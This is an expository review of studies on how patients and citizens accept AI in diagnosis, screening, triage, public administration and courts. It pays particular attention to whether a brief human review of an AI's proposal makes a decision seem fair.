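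A general dislike of AI in China is an unlikely explanation. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed patients in 43 countries and found that 55% of those in Asia would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, compared with 36% in Europe. Asia is a broad category, but this result doesn't suggest that patients there object to AI doing clerical work. The difference in outcome questions doesn't explain much either, because the Germans also rated the doctor as no less trustworthy when the AI highlighted features.

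The difference more likely comes from how each study described the doctor without AI. The German participants read only that a physician examined the images and made a diagnosis. Dr Zhang promised to rely solely on personal experience and manual review, which may sound like an offer of special care. Clerical AI may therefore look worse partly because it was compared with that promise. Adding a version of Dr Zhang who never mentions AI would be an easy way to test this.

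The kind of medical work may also matter. An eye doctor interprets images, and most people can see how software might spot a small lesion. A patient with a persistent headache mainly needs someone to ask questions and remember the answers over time. Jiang and colleagues argue that Chinese family doctors offer continuity more than speed, so any visible AI can seem to take some of that continuity away. The German visits took place at unfamiliar clinics or with a stand-in doctor, so patients had no existing relationship to lose. Both explanations are plausible, and the two studies differ in too many ways to choose between them. A clinic would be unwise to assume from the German results that patients will welcome software at any stage before the diagnosis.

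### Who should make the diagnosis

Between February and November 2023, Busch and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals, far more people than the experiments included. About half were in radiology departments. When asked about different uses of certified AI software, 68% were positive about giving doctors a second opinion, 59% about analysing X-rays and 55% about diagnosing cancer. Support was lower where the AI did more of the work on a more serious disease, but the highest and lowest figures differ by only 13 percentage points, and many of the remaining patients were neutral.

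The patients disagreed much less about who should make the final decision. Busch and colleagues asked them to choose how they would want to receive a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors.

| Arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| AI and physicians together, physicians decide | 72.9% |
| AI and physicians together, equal authority | 13.6% |
| AI and physicians together, AI decides | 2.5% |
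| AI alone | 4.4% |

When asked about AI and physicians that were equally accurate, 89% of patients wanted the two to work together. This preference partly reflects common sense, because two equally accurate readers who make different mistakes are likely to do better together than either would alone, whether or not one of them is human. It is more telling that about four in five of these patients gave physicians the final decision, even though accuracy was equal. Fewer patients wanted physicians to work without AI than wanted AI to have the last word or work alone, though both groups were small.

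The same patients seem much more willing to rely on AI in another question, where 43% agreed that they would trust it to make a vital decision for them. But that question described the AI as highly accurate and didn't offer a doctor as an alternative. Someone can trust AI with a vital decision in an emergency and still prefer a doctor when one is available. Half of the patients in very good health would trust AI with such a decision, compared with only 26% of those in very poor health. Surveys of healthy volunteers may therefore overstate acceptance among the sickest patients, who are likely to encounter medical AI most often.

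This was another convenience sample, and the answers are three years old. Hellmich (2025) reports that a follow-up with the same questionnaire is under way.

An American survey seems to show that people accept AI helping a doctor far more readily than AI diagnosing alone. *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (Medical Economics, January 2026) reported that only 17% of respondents trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems, while people were more optimistic about AI that helps clinicians detect cancer. The working paper behind the story, *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT* (Sobolev and Sleboda, 2025), gives a slightly lower figure. Of 10,035 US adults surveyed in 2024, 15.1% would trust an AI diagnosis at least as much as an expert's. The other 85% include people who were not sure.

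For the cancer example, 713 of the respondents read about an algorithm that finds precancerous changes in images of the cervix. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its potential at 3.71, their excitement at 3.32, their trust at 3.18 and their fear at 2.54. The description never mentioned a doctor, but it said the algorithm was accurate and could "revolutionize" screening, especially where resources are scarce. People in the first survey compared AI with an expert, while those in the second rated a promising invention on its own, so someone could give it 4 out of 5 for trust and still trust an expert more. Sobolev and Sleboda read the gap between the surveys as support for AI that informs doctors without replacing them, but their data do not show that a doctor's presence made the difference.

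### Breast screening: assistant, second reader, triage tool or sole reader

Breast screening allows a better comparison, because the same software can take several roles in reading the same mammogram. In many national programmes, two specialists read each mammogram independently, and a third opinion or a meeting settles disagreements. AI can assist both specialists, replace one of them, sort the mammograms so that specialists see only some, or read them all alone.

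Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, tested all four roles in a conjoint experiment with 802 Australians aged 40 to 74. The screening programmes varied in the AI's role, accuracy and owner, the women whose data had trained it, the use of patients' data, and the waiting time for results. The researchers estimated a weight *w* for each feature. The formula e^*w* / (1 + e^*w*) converts this weight into a choice share, the chance that someone picks a programme with that feature over an otherwise identical one in which two specialists both see the AI's results.

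| Role of the AI | Weight | Chance of being chosen over two specialists with AI | How much sooner results would have to arrive to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces one of two specialists | −0.300 | 43% | 10 days |
| Triage: specialists see only images not at "very low risk" | −0.628 | 35% | 21 days |
| Reads alone | −1.153 | 24% | 39 days |

Australian women currently wait about 14 days for results, so no programme could deliver them soon enough to make up for AI triage, let alone for AI working without a human reader. Pearce and colleagues predicted a much smaller effect from replacing one reader with AI. Among women who had attended screening before, it would lower attendance by 5.3% compared with giving both readers the AI's results.

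People minded AI triage about twice as much as an AI second reader, even though triage comes first in the process, so they don't seem to object only to AI at late stages. The reason is probably that triage can leave the final decision to the AI. In the option that Pearce and colleagues described, specialists never examine a mammogram that the AI has marked as very low risk, so the AI alone gives the woman the all-clear. When AI replaces one reader, by contrast, a specialist still looks at every image.

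Respondents also disagreed sharply, which the averages don't show. Pearce and colleagues sorted them into three groups. The first, 40% of respondents, cared most about accuracy and had no reliable objection to AI triage or even to AI alone. Another 42% disliked every step away from two human readers, and disliked AI alone by far the most. The remaining 18% objected most to triage and to foreign commercial ownership. The estimates for this last group look unstable, since they imply that the group preferred less accurate software, so it would be rash to design a programme around them.

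Studies from other countries also find support for human involvement, but they differ on how much more patients would let AI do. According to *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, British women gave the most support to AI as a reading aid or as one of two readers and the least to AI triage, while Norwegian women preferred one radiologist plus AI. Dutch women wanted the radiologist to read first and the AI second, as did the German eye patients. Most Serbian women wanted radiologists to work without any AI assistance. By contrast, *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* describes a Swedish study that found strong support even for fully autonomous reading. Different questionnaires may explain some of this variation, so the results are not a reliable ranking of national attitudes.

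Patients who already have symptoms give similar answers. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, 61% of 1,534 patients at a breast clinic agreed to have a radiologist and an AI tool read their mammogram, and 67% rejected AI as the only reader.

Acceptance may also depend on whether triage adds or removes attention. In an Italian survey by Pesapane and colleagues, summarised in *Patients' Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 90% of women thought AI could help to identify cases that need further investigation. This form of triage gives some women extra attention without taking any away from the rest. In the same survey, 94% said a radiologist should always give an interpretation, which rules out the kind of triage that the Australians disliked. Respondents who are asked only about "AI triage" have to guess which kind is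 meant. This may be why *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, a survey of 120 people, found almost as much acceptance of AI-assisted triage (44.5%) as of AI-assisted reading (about half).

### Emergency triage and scarce treatment

Outside screening, two hospital surveys of AI triage reached nearly opposite results.

*Patients' views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 198 patients who came for brain or spine scans at a hospital in Aachen, Germany, in 2022 and 2023. The 161 who completed the final questionnaire could tick the areas in which they favoured AI. Of those who answered, 87% ticked diagnostics and 73% at least one use in therapy, but only 28% ticked at least one use in triage. For therapy, 65% favoured AI for help during procedures and 55% for treatment decisions.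 For triage, 25% favoured it for deciding the order of patients and 17% for selecting patients.

Baldus and colleagues conclude that patients reject AI triage, but their evidence is an unticked box, which may also mean indifference or uncertainty about the question. The same patients ticked the boxes for diagnosis and therapy far more often, though, so the difference between tasks still needs explaining. Even among patients who approved of AI in healthcare in general, 73% did not approve of it for triage. Baldus and colleagues suggest that many patients do not understand how triage works and find it frightening, and that doubts about AI add to this.

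Nasser, Morris and colleagues (2024) surveyed 150 patients in a Toronto emergency waiting room for *Considerations for emergency department virtual triage*. Of these, 85% would consider using an electronic triage tool from home, and 71% would be comfortable following its advice to see their family doctor or a virtual emergency service instead of coming in. Another 15% said it would depend on factors such as how bad their symptoms were. In 32 further interviews, patients saw the tool as most useful when they could not tell how urgent a problem was. One patient who had survived a stroke with vague symptoms worried that the tool would have missed it.

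The Canadian tool and the German tick box give AI different amounts of power. A patient at home chooses to consult the Canadian tool and can ignore the result and go to hospital anyway, so the patient keeps what Thibaut and Walker call decision control. The German hospital software would put the patient in a queue that somebody else runs, and a mistake could mean waiting for hours with a serious illness. The Toronto patients also had a reason to like the idea, because they were sitting in a crowded waiting room when they were asked. The main question used the phrase "electronic triage process" and did not mention AI, so some may have pictured a simple online form.

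Support looks much weaker when people choose between the tool and a person. In Misro's abstract for the *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*, 80% of 74 British participants were comfortable with a nurse doing emergency triage and 20% were ready to use an AI chatbot. The evidence is weak, because a company in the field ran the study and excluded 28 people with poor digital skills. But excluding them should have raised the chatbot's score, which makes the low result more notable. Reactions are less negative when AI only supports emergency staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* reports average acceptance of 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 4 among 312 people, slightly above the midpoint.

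Direct evidence on scarce treatment, such as the last intensive-care bed or a donor organ, is harder to find. The nearest figure is the 17% in Aachen who favoured AI for selecting patients, the lowest support for any task in that survey. Baldus and colleagues did not ask whether patients would accept a doctor or a committee making the same selection, so the figure doesn't show whether the objection is specific to AI. Some of those who did not tick the box may object to anyone choosing who gets treatment. Patients may also worry that software would overlook what is particular about their case, a concern that psychologists call uniqueness neglect.

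## In public administration, which stages do citizens accept handing to AI?

Citizens mostly accept AI that advises officials but dislike letting it decide alone, much as patients want software to assist their doctor. Beyond that, the evidence is thinner than in medicine. Most studies compare whole decisions made with and without AI, or easy tasks with hard ones, so they rarely show at which stage people start to object. Some citizens prefer AI because they distrust the official, a motive that was rare among patients.

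### A quarter of the say

Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues (2024), in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, ran three studies in the UK on how much say AI should have in public decisions. Respondents did not want to exclude AI, but they wanted it to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and they preferred it to advise these people rather than decide by itself. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, report that more than 60% would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight and politicians 75%.

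A 25% weight for AI is hard to match to a stage of a decision. Suppose an official and a program each score a grant application from 0 to 100, and the office pays if the weighted average reaches 50. The official gives 55 and the program 30. The average is 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 30 = 48.75, so the office refuses an applicant whom the official would have accepted. If the program only advised, the official could see the 30 and pay anyway. People who approve of a 25% share may be picturing a program that only advises. We also don't know how many of them would have preferred an arrangement without AI.

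Haesevoets and colleagues also divided legitimacy into three parts: input (whether citizens have a say), throughput (whether the procedure is fair and transparent) and output (whether the results are good). Respondents thought AI contributed less to legitimacy than the human decision-makers did, and that it contributed mainly to output, as human experts do. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) found in *Support for AI in Public Administration* that, on output alone, people trusted AI nearly as much as they trusted experts. Much of the objection to AI therefore seems to concern who has a say and how officials reach the decision.

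Respondents also found AI more suitable for matters that were not ideologically charged. Someone might let a program decide which road to resurface first but not want even its advice on how many refugees to admit, in which case the subject would matter more to them than the stage.

### Who proposes the site of a wind farm

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) came close to testing a single stage of a decision on a contested subject. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 Germans read about one of two procedures for choosing where to build wind turbines. In one, an AI proposed sites using technical and geographical data and figures on local acceptance. In the other, a citizens' council made the first selection. A regional authority had to approve the sites in both procedures, so officials kept the final decision and only the source of the recommendation differed.

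Half the respondents also read a message that presented energy as a matter of national security. The table shows the other half's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What respondents rated | Citizens' council proposes | AI proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people like them could influence the process (input) | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| Whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate (throughput) | 3.08 | 3.09 |
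| Whether it would achieve its goals, such as a secure energy supply (output) | 3.40 | 3.42 |
| Whether they accepted and agreed with the decision (output) | 3.33 | 3.30 |

Only the difference in influence is statistically reliable, at 0.23 points across all versions, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence against AI, because a citizens' council exists to give residents a say and German planners do not routinely use one. Lünich and colleagues point out that the difference might be smaller if AI were compared with an ordinary administrative procedure.

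More surprisingly, respondents found the procedure about equally fair whether software or fellow citizens drew up the list. The 95% confidence interval excludes an advantage for the council of more than 0.11 points. The security message made no reliable difference to any rating. Lünich and colleagues found no sign that urgency made people more willing to use AI or made them want someone clearly responsible, two effects they had thought possible.

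Respondents' opinions of wind power mattered far more than who proposed the sites. Other things being equal, each extra point of support for wind power went with a rating 0.88 points higher for agreement with the decision and 0.48 points higher for fairness. People seem to have judged the fairness of the procedure partly by whether they wanted the turbines.

Support for AI looks much higher in these results than in a German survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, where only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. They suggest that people judge a concrete case more pragmatically than an abstract idea. The survey's general question may also have made people think of AI governing alone. An earlier experiment by Starke and Lünich on European Union decisions supports this second explanation. According to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people consistently saw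 fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate, and legitimacy rose when AI supported human decision-makers. In the same experiment, people rated decisions that politicians made with AI as highly as purely human ones on procedure and results.

### Routine tasks and complex ones

In November 2024, Pickering and colleagues asked people in the UK and Japan how much they would support AI performing "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in public administration. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 987 British respondents averaged 2.72 for simple tasks and 2.23 for complex ones. The 2,157 Japanese respondents averaged 3.08 and 2.75. The researchers conclude that citizens of both countries are relatively open to AI in routine work, but the British average is below the midpoint of 3 even for simple tasks. The survey introduced both as uses of AI "in politics", which may have lowered support.

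Complexity is also different from stage. A complex asylum claim involves simple tasks such as sorting documents by date, and issuing a simple parking permit is still a final decision. Respondents had to think of their own examples, so the half-point gap in the UK may reflect a dislike of AI in later stages, in more serious cases, or in both.

As in the Lithuanian court survey, differences between people were larger than differences between tasks. Age, education, political views and trust explained 12% of the variation in British support for AI in simple tasks. When Pickering and colleagues also counted answers to three questions about AI in general, such as whether it has many beneficial applications, the share rose to 39%. Part of that rise is unsurprising, since people who answer one question about AI favourably tend to answer others the same way.

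Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, tested the effect of complexity in an experiment with 109 Dutch public employees. They judged the use of algorithms in their own managers' decisions, so they responded as staff rather than as citizens. According to Lünich and colleagues' summary, employees thought that complex decisions were fairer when made by a human than by an algorithm, and fairest when made by both together. This suggests that complexity makes people want a human involved, but that they still accept the use of an algorithm. However, the sample is small, and Pickering and colleagues cite an experiment by Ingrams and colleagues in which people did not necessarily reject AI more strongly for complex tasks than for simple ones.

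Most of these respondents only read about AI, but in *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 people used a self-service kiosk. Researchers simulated the kiosk's responses, which participants took to be automatic (a "Wizard-of-Oz" study). Everyone renewed an identity card, a routine, low-stakes task, and applied for social housing, where the stakes are high and officials have discretion. For some participants the AI decided alone, for others it decided under human supervision, and for the rest a human decided with the AI's advice.

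The researchers found no significant effects of either the task or the arrangement, but the study was too small to rule them out. Each arrangement had about 14 people, and a comparison of two groups that size would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in four. The comparison between the identity card and social housing tasks was more sensitive because everyone did both, but it could still have missed a modest difference.

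The interviews were more informative, because they revealed wishes that a fairness rating can miss. Participants valued human involvement and wanted it to be meaningful, not symbolic. They wanted to talk to a person during fact-finding, before the decision, so that the system would take their circumstances into account, and again afterwards for help with an appeal. A rule that an official must sign the final decision would provide neither conversation. The interviews covered only a few dozen people, so they can't show how common these wishes are.

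### Assessing families and writing up their files

*Algorithmic governance* (2025), a paper by Finnish researchers, reports an experiment on an earlier stage in a much more sensitive area, child protection. In it, 842 senior public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens judged descriptions of automated decision-making that varied in whether the algorithm was transparent and whether a human had discretion over the decision. Transparency and human discretion both raised perceived legitimacy, and both mattered more to administrators than to citizens.

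The researchers seem to have expected a different result. *AI in the Public Eye*, an earlier abstract apparently from the same project, predicted that citizens would be more reluctant than civil servants to delegate decisions to an algorithm and would care more about openness. It describes the automated task as assessing what a child needs, which belongs to the analysis stage. Administrators may value discretion more because they know what it is for, or because it is their own. Citizens may also have read the descriptions less carefully, which would shrink every effect. Senior officials who assume that the public cares about human discretion as strongly as they do may be overestimating the public's concern.

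Experiments of this kind don't show whether the children are better off. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this in a field experiment that randomly gave some American child protection workers access to an algorithm when deciding which reports to investigate. Child injuries fell by 29%, and the agency surveilled Black children less. Workers also examined other information in the file more carefully when the algorithm drew attention to it. A parent might still consider it illegitimate for software to score the family.

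The closest evidence on AI that writes up files comes from Nesta, a British innovation charity. In its polling, 34% opposed the use of AI in social care and 29% supported it. But 83% of participants in its deliberative research felt positively about a tool that takes notes for social workers. That tool affects only the record of the facts, while "AI in social care" could mean a program that decides whether someone gets a carer.

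These two results differ in method as well as stage. Participants in deliberative research hear about a tool before they judge it, and this alone can raise support. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*) found in an experiment with a control group that, overall, participants became more supportive of AI in reallocating refugees, in a welfare-to-work programme and in parole decisions after learning about and discussing these uses.

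Extending the 83% to software that summarises asylum or benefits files would also be risky. A social worker who attended the conversation can notice when the notes are wrong, but an asylum officer who reads a two-page summary of a 200-page file may never learn what the software left out, just as the official in the benefits example never opened the physiotherapist's report. There seems to be no good survey of whether applicants would accept such summaries, although a summary may shape the decision more than a formal recommendation would.

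### Fraud flags and risk scores

Triage in a public office often means choosing whom to investigate. This stage has the best-known scandals and some of the weakest evidence on public opinion. Pickering and colleagues mention the Dutch controversy over automated detection of welfare fraud, where public concern about fairness accompanied legal challenges and the suspension of programmes. But court cases and protests reflect the views of people who object strongly, and a suspended programme may have had many quiet supporters. No experiment seems to have varied only whether software or staff flagged suspicious claims, while keeping the official's final decision the same.

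Such an experiment would need careful wording, because respondents will judge a fraud flag differently depending on whom they imagine it affecting. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software flags 80 of these, along with 5% of the honest claims, or 495. Honest people then make up 86% of everyone flagged. Respondents who think of the 80 will probably approve, but those who think of the 495 may not, even if an official later clears them all, since their payments may stop in the meantime.

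General polls give only hints. Nesta found that 38% of people opposed AI in policing and criminal justice, while 28% supported it. Fraud detection is closer to this kind of work than to clerical work. In Ipsos' *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services*, 41% of Britons were comfortable with AI handling administrative tasks to save public money. In the same research, 38% supported AI triage in the National Health Service to reduce waiting times, while 52% preferred to keep triage in human hands. Support for the two uses was close even though triage sounds more consequential than paperwork, possibly because the triage question mentioned shorter waits and not just savings.

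### When people distrust the official more than the machine

Traffic enforcement is the best-known case in which people sometimes prefer automation. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, started from the theory that citizens view public services more favourably when the staff share their background. If so, people who see few officers like themselves have a reason to prefer a machine. In *Humans or Machines*, which seems to be the conference version of the study, participants read a mock local news story about a junction where drivers kept running the red light and causing accidents. The city could use a camera or a police officer to catch them. Under some circumstances, people preferred the camera.

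*Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?* tested the motive more directly in a later American experiment, which presented traffic cameras to some respondents as a way to reduce racial bias in policing. This raised the odds of supporting cameras by a factor of 1.88. If half of the public supported cameras to begin with, support would rise to about 65%, though anything from 53% to 76% would fit the data. Still, respondents saw removing the officer's discretion as a reason to favour the cameras.

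This preference may not carry over to benefits or asylum. A red-light camera records a simple fact, and the fine follows almost automatically, so an official has little to weigh. The camera also spares the driver an encounter with an officer who can choose whom to pull over and how to treat them. Fraud software, by contrast, infers suspicion from patterns in data, and the claimant may still face an investigator.

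Distrust of officials does appear in other areas, however. In a study described in the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people were asked how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI in public-sector hiring. The researchers varied the order of the questions and found that thinking about AI could make people more critical of the human recruiters. People also favour AI where they think officials have too much discretion, according to the university's summary of an experiment by Horvath and colleagues on visas and parking permits.

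Giving officials an AI adviser may also change what kind of officials people want. In survey experiments reported in *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens' Expectations*, Norwegians tended to place less importance on officials' technical expertise when the officials used AI, and sometimes wanted officials more similar to themselves. This fits the idea that people would rely on software for knowledge and on officials to understand their lives. An AI adviser would therefore not necessarily settle complaints about who works in the office.

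In both countries, Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more also supported AI more. This suggests that distrust of officials is not the main reason for supporting AI. In the UK, each extra point of trust in government on a seven-point scale went with 0.13 points more support for AI in simple tasks, before the researchers accounted for attitudes to AI. In *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, 20 Norwegians who saw a prototype of an AI welfare service were generally positive about it, and the researchers attributed this partly to high trust in government.

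Both patterns can hold because distrusting an official is different from distrusting the government. A driver who expects a particular officer to be biased can avoid that officer by dealing with a camera instead. A citizen who distrusts the whole government gains much less from the camera, since the same government buys the software and decides what it looks for. That citizen also has reason to worry that no one could later reverse the delegation, a problem Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) raise about AI in government. Researchers could separate the two kinds of distrust by varying who controls the camera, for instance the police department or an independent body.

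## Is a human final say enough, and how much must the human do?

Across courts, clinics and public offices, people accept AI more readily when a human makes the final decision. But most surveys don't specify how much time that person spends on it, which could be a week or ten seconds. The kiosk users in the social housing study wanted the person to do more than sign off. Larger experiments, however, suggest that many people find a procedure about as fair as a purely human one even if the person in charge only briefly reviews the AI's proposal. Research on whether that person would notice a mistake is less reassuring.

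### Four ways of dividing the work

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about one of four procedures, applied in turn to policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Each procedure required a person or a machine to make a prediction, such as whether a pupil would graduate. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the procedure was and how accurate they expected the prediction to be.

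| Procedure | Fairness, all tasks | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI analyses the case, a human always does a full analysis too and decides | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| AI analyses the case, a human only sometimes does so but can still decide otherwise | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
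| AI alone, and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

Participants rated AI with a full human analysis as fairest and AI alone as least fair. The 0.56-point difference between the two is a little over a third of a standard deviation, if ratings varied as much as the researchers assumed in their calculations. All four average ratings were above the scale's midpoint.

Overall, participants rated a human deciding alone and an AI with occasional human analysis about the same, and the 0.05-point difference could easily be due to chance. But the results varied across the three settings. In school admissions, participants rated the AI with occasional human analysis 0.29 points below a fully human decision, a reliable difference. In refugee placement there was almost no difference, and in policing they rated the AI with occasional human analysis 0.23 points higher, though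 that could be due to chance.

Policing stands out because participants rated the human officer low, no better than the machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had damaged trust in officers. In the school case, an admissions board made the decision, and people may trust a group more than a single official. An office that wants to know whether occasional human analysis will seem fair enough should therefore first ask how fair people think its staff are.

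### What expected accuracy explains

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used a mediation analysis to find out why ratings differed. This method splits the effect of a procedure on fairness into two parts. The indirect part runs through accuracy: the procedure changes how accurate people expect the prediction to be, which in turn changes how fair they find it. The direct part is everything else. If a procedure changes expected accuracy by *a* points, and each point of expected accuracy goes with *b* points of fairness, then

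total effect = direct effect + *a* × *b*.

Suppose that *b* is 0.6. Compared with a human alone, AI with a full human analysis raised expected accuracy by 0.30 points, so accuracy would account for 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 points of its 0.31-point advantage in fairness. AI alone lowered expected accuracy by 0.07 points, so accuracy would account for only 0.04 points of its 0.25-point disadvantage in fairness, leaving 0.21 points unexplained.

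The value of *b* here is made up, but the actual analysis gave similar results. Accuracy explained much of the preference for AI with a full human analysis, and the remaining preference was only marginally significant. Accuracy explained almost none of the dislike of AI alone. Participants expected the machine to predict about as well as a human but still found it less fair.

Participants expected occasional human analysis to be slightly more accurate than a human alone, but rated it slightly less fair. When the researchers controlled for expected accuracy, the fairness gap widened and became marginally significant. People may have disliked the official's neglect of the cases but forgiven it because they expected good predictions.

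The mediation analysis may overstate how much accuracy matters. The researchers randomly assigned the procedures but not the beliefs about accuracy, which is a well-known weakness of this method. Participants also gave both ratings one after the other, so someone who liked a procedure may have rated it highly on everything. The finding about AI alone is stronger, because this bias should have made accuracy seem to explain the dislike of machines too, but accuracy didn't appear to explain it.

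The ratings also don't show that people want a mixture of human and machine in particular. AI with a full human analysis was the only procedure in which every case got two analyses. People might have been just as pleased with two officials who each studied the file, but the experiment didn't test that. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also point out that combining AI with a full human analysis saves no work, because the human still analyses every case.

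### When a brief review is enough

Three years later, the same two researchers and three colleagues ran two experiments on legal decisions (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*). The 7,651 participants judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration (a private alternative to court) made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. They rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, but this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation, even minimally.

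ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, summarised an earlier version of the study, which had more than 4,800 observations. In that version, the judge reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly, both in the hybrid court and in the court without AI. This design separated dislike of AI from dislike of hasty judges. Even a brief review closed the gap completely.

In the published study, the hybrid procedure closed the gap between robot and human courts completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The earlier version had found that Black participants saw a smaller gap to begin with. These findings are compatible, since a human reviewer could halve a gap of 0.4 points in one group and eliminate a gap of 0.8 points in another. The procedure may have had less effect among Black liberals because people who expect judges to be biased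 are less reassured when a judge looks at the case. This would fit the low ratings for police officers in the 2023 study, though neither result tests it directly.

Other experiments on hybrid decisions mostly agree. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, showed 264 people a legal decision and varied the information about who had made it. Participants rated the AI judge as less fair in its procedure and its treatment of people, but they rated a human–AI judge much like a human one. The study was small, though, and if its three groups were equal, with 88 people each, it had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the hybrid and human judges. An older experiment by Simmons, cited by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, had 600 participants and found no difference in fairness between bail decisions that a judge made with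 and without a computer program.

However, people do not clearly rate hybrids of human and algorithm above humans alone. Lünich and colleagues report that in Nagtegaal's small study of Dutch public employees, the combination was rated best for complex tasks. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach read the same results as placing the combination between human and algorithm, and not reliably different from the human. Their reading gives less support to the idea that people see hybrids as combining the strengths of both.

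### Why thoroughness mattered in one study and hardly at all in the other

The two large studies agree more than they seem to. In the 2023 experiment, occasional human analysis closed about four-fifths of the gap between AI alone and a human alone (0.20 of 0.25 points). Thorough human work brought an additional gain of 0.36 points, which Chen and colleagues did not find. They had thousands of participants, so they would probably have noticed a difference of that size.

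Part of the contrast is probably due to how the two studies described minimal human involvement. In the 2023 study, the official usually skipped the analysis and let the algorithm's assessment stand. In the later study, at least in the earlier version that ACLE summarised, the judge briefly reviewed the case. Participants could imagine an experienced judge quickly seeing whether a recommendation makes sense, but it is harder to think as well of an official who usually does no analysis.

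The task may also matter. The 2023 participants valued thorough human work mainly because they expected it to improve a prediction. Sentencing and arbitration depend less on prediction, and people may care more that the judgment comes from someone with the right to make it. If so, thoroughness should matter more for bail, which depends on whether the defendant will reoffend or fail to appear, than for arbitration. Chen and colleagues' experiments covered both, so researchers could check this.

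Who the human is may matter more than how long they spend on the review. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* combined 21 interviews with an experiment on 223 people that varied the human decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of its data. Only the profile changed how able, well-meaning and honest participants thought the decision-maker was, and perceived ability and honesty in turn affected perceived fairness. The title "judge" may convey much of that ability and honesty, so participants may hardly need to hear about the review itself.

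Another, simpler explanation is that each participant in the large studies saw only one version, and it is hard to judge whether a review is too brief without a longer one to compare it with. A defendant who learned that the judge in the next courtroom spends an hour on the same kind of case might react differently.

People do react badly when told that the human has stopped judging, though few offices would tell them. Participants in Fine and colleagues' study thought much less of a judge who relied fully on AI, Chinese patients were less willing to stay with a doctor who did the same, and German patients trusted an AI-supported diagnosis more when the physician judged first. Most likely, people want a human to form some view of the case but don't much mind how much work goes into it.

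People who use algorithms themselves show a similar pattern. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let participants choose whether to rely on an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. Participants were much more willing to do so if they could adjust the forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. But these participants held the control themselves, whereas a benefits claimant gains none when an official may adjust the software's recommendation. The study is therefore better evidence about whether officials will accept AI advice than about whether claimants will.

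### Do reviewers correct the AI?

If people react to a brief review much as they do to a thorough one, an office has little reason to pay for thorough ones. Human analysis of 10,000 benefit claims takes about 6,700 hours at 40 minutes each, but about 330 hours at two minutes each. An office that chooses two minutes may end up with nominal oversight, in which a person is officially responsible for reviewing the AI's proposals but rarely examines or changes them. Chen and colleagues warn that such review could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate, which they call human-washing. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use that term, by analogy with greenwashing, for language that shows AI systems in the best possible light. They object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests safety without specifying what the human does or achieves.

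Many laws require little more than a human's presence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Canada goes further and requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI.

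Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, an assumption most research contradicts. In Green's view, the policies are worse than useless because they make officials and the public feel safe about faulty tools. They also let agencies and software companies shift the blame for errors to the low-level employee who approved them.

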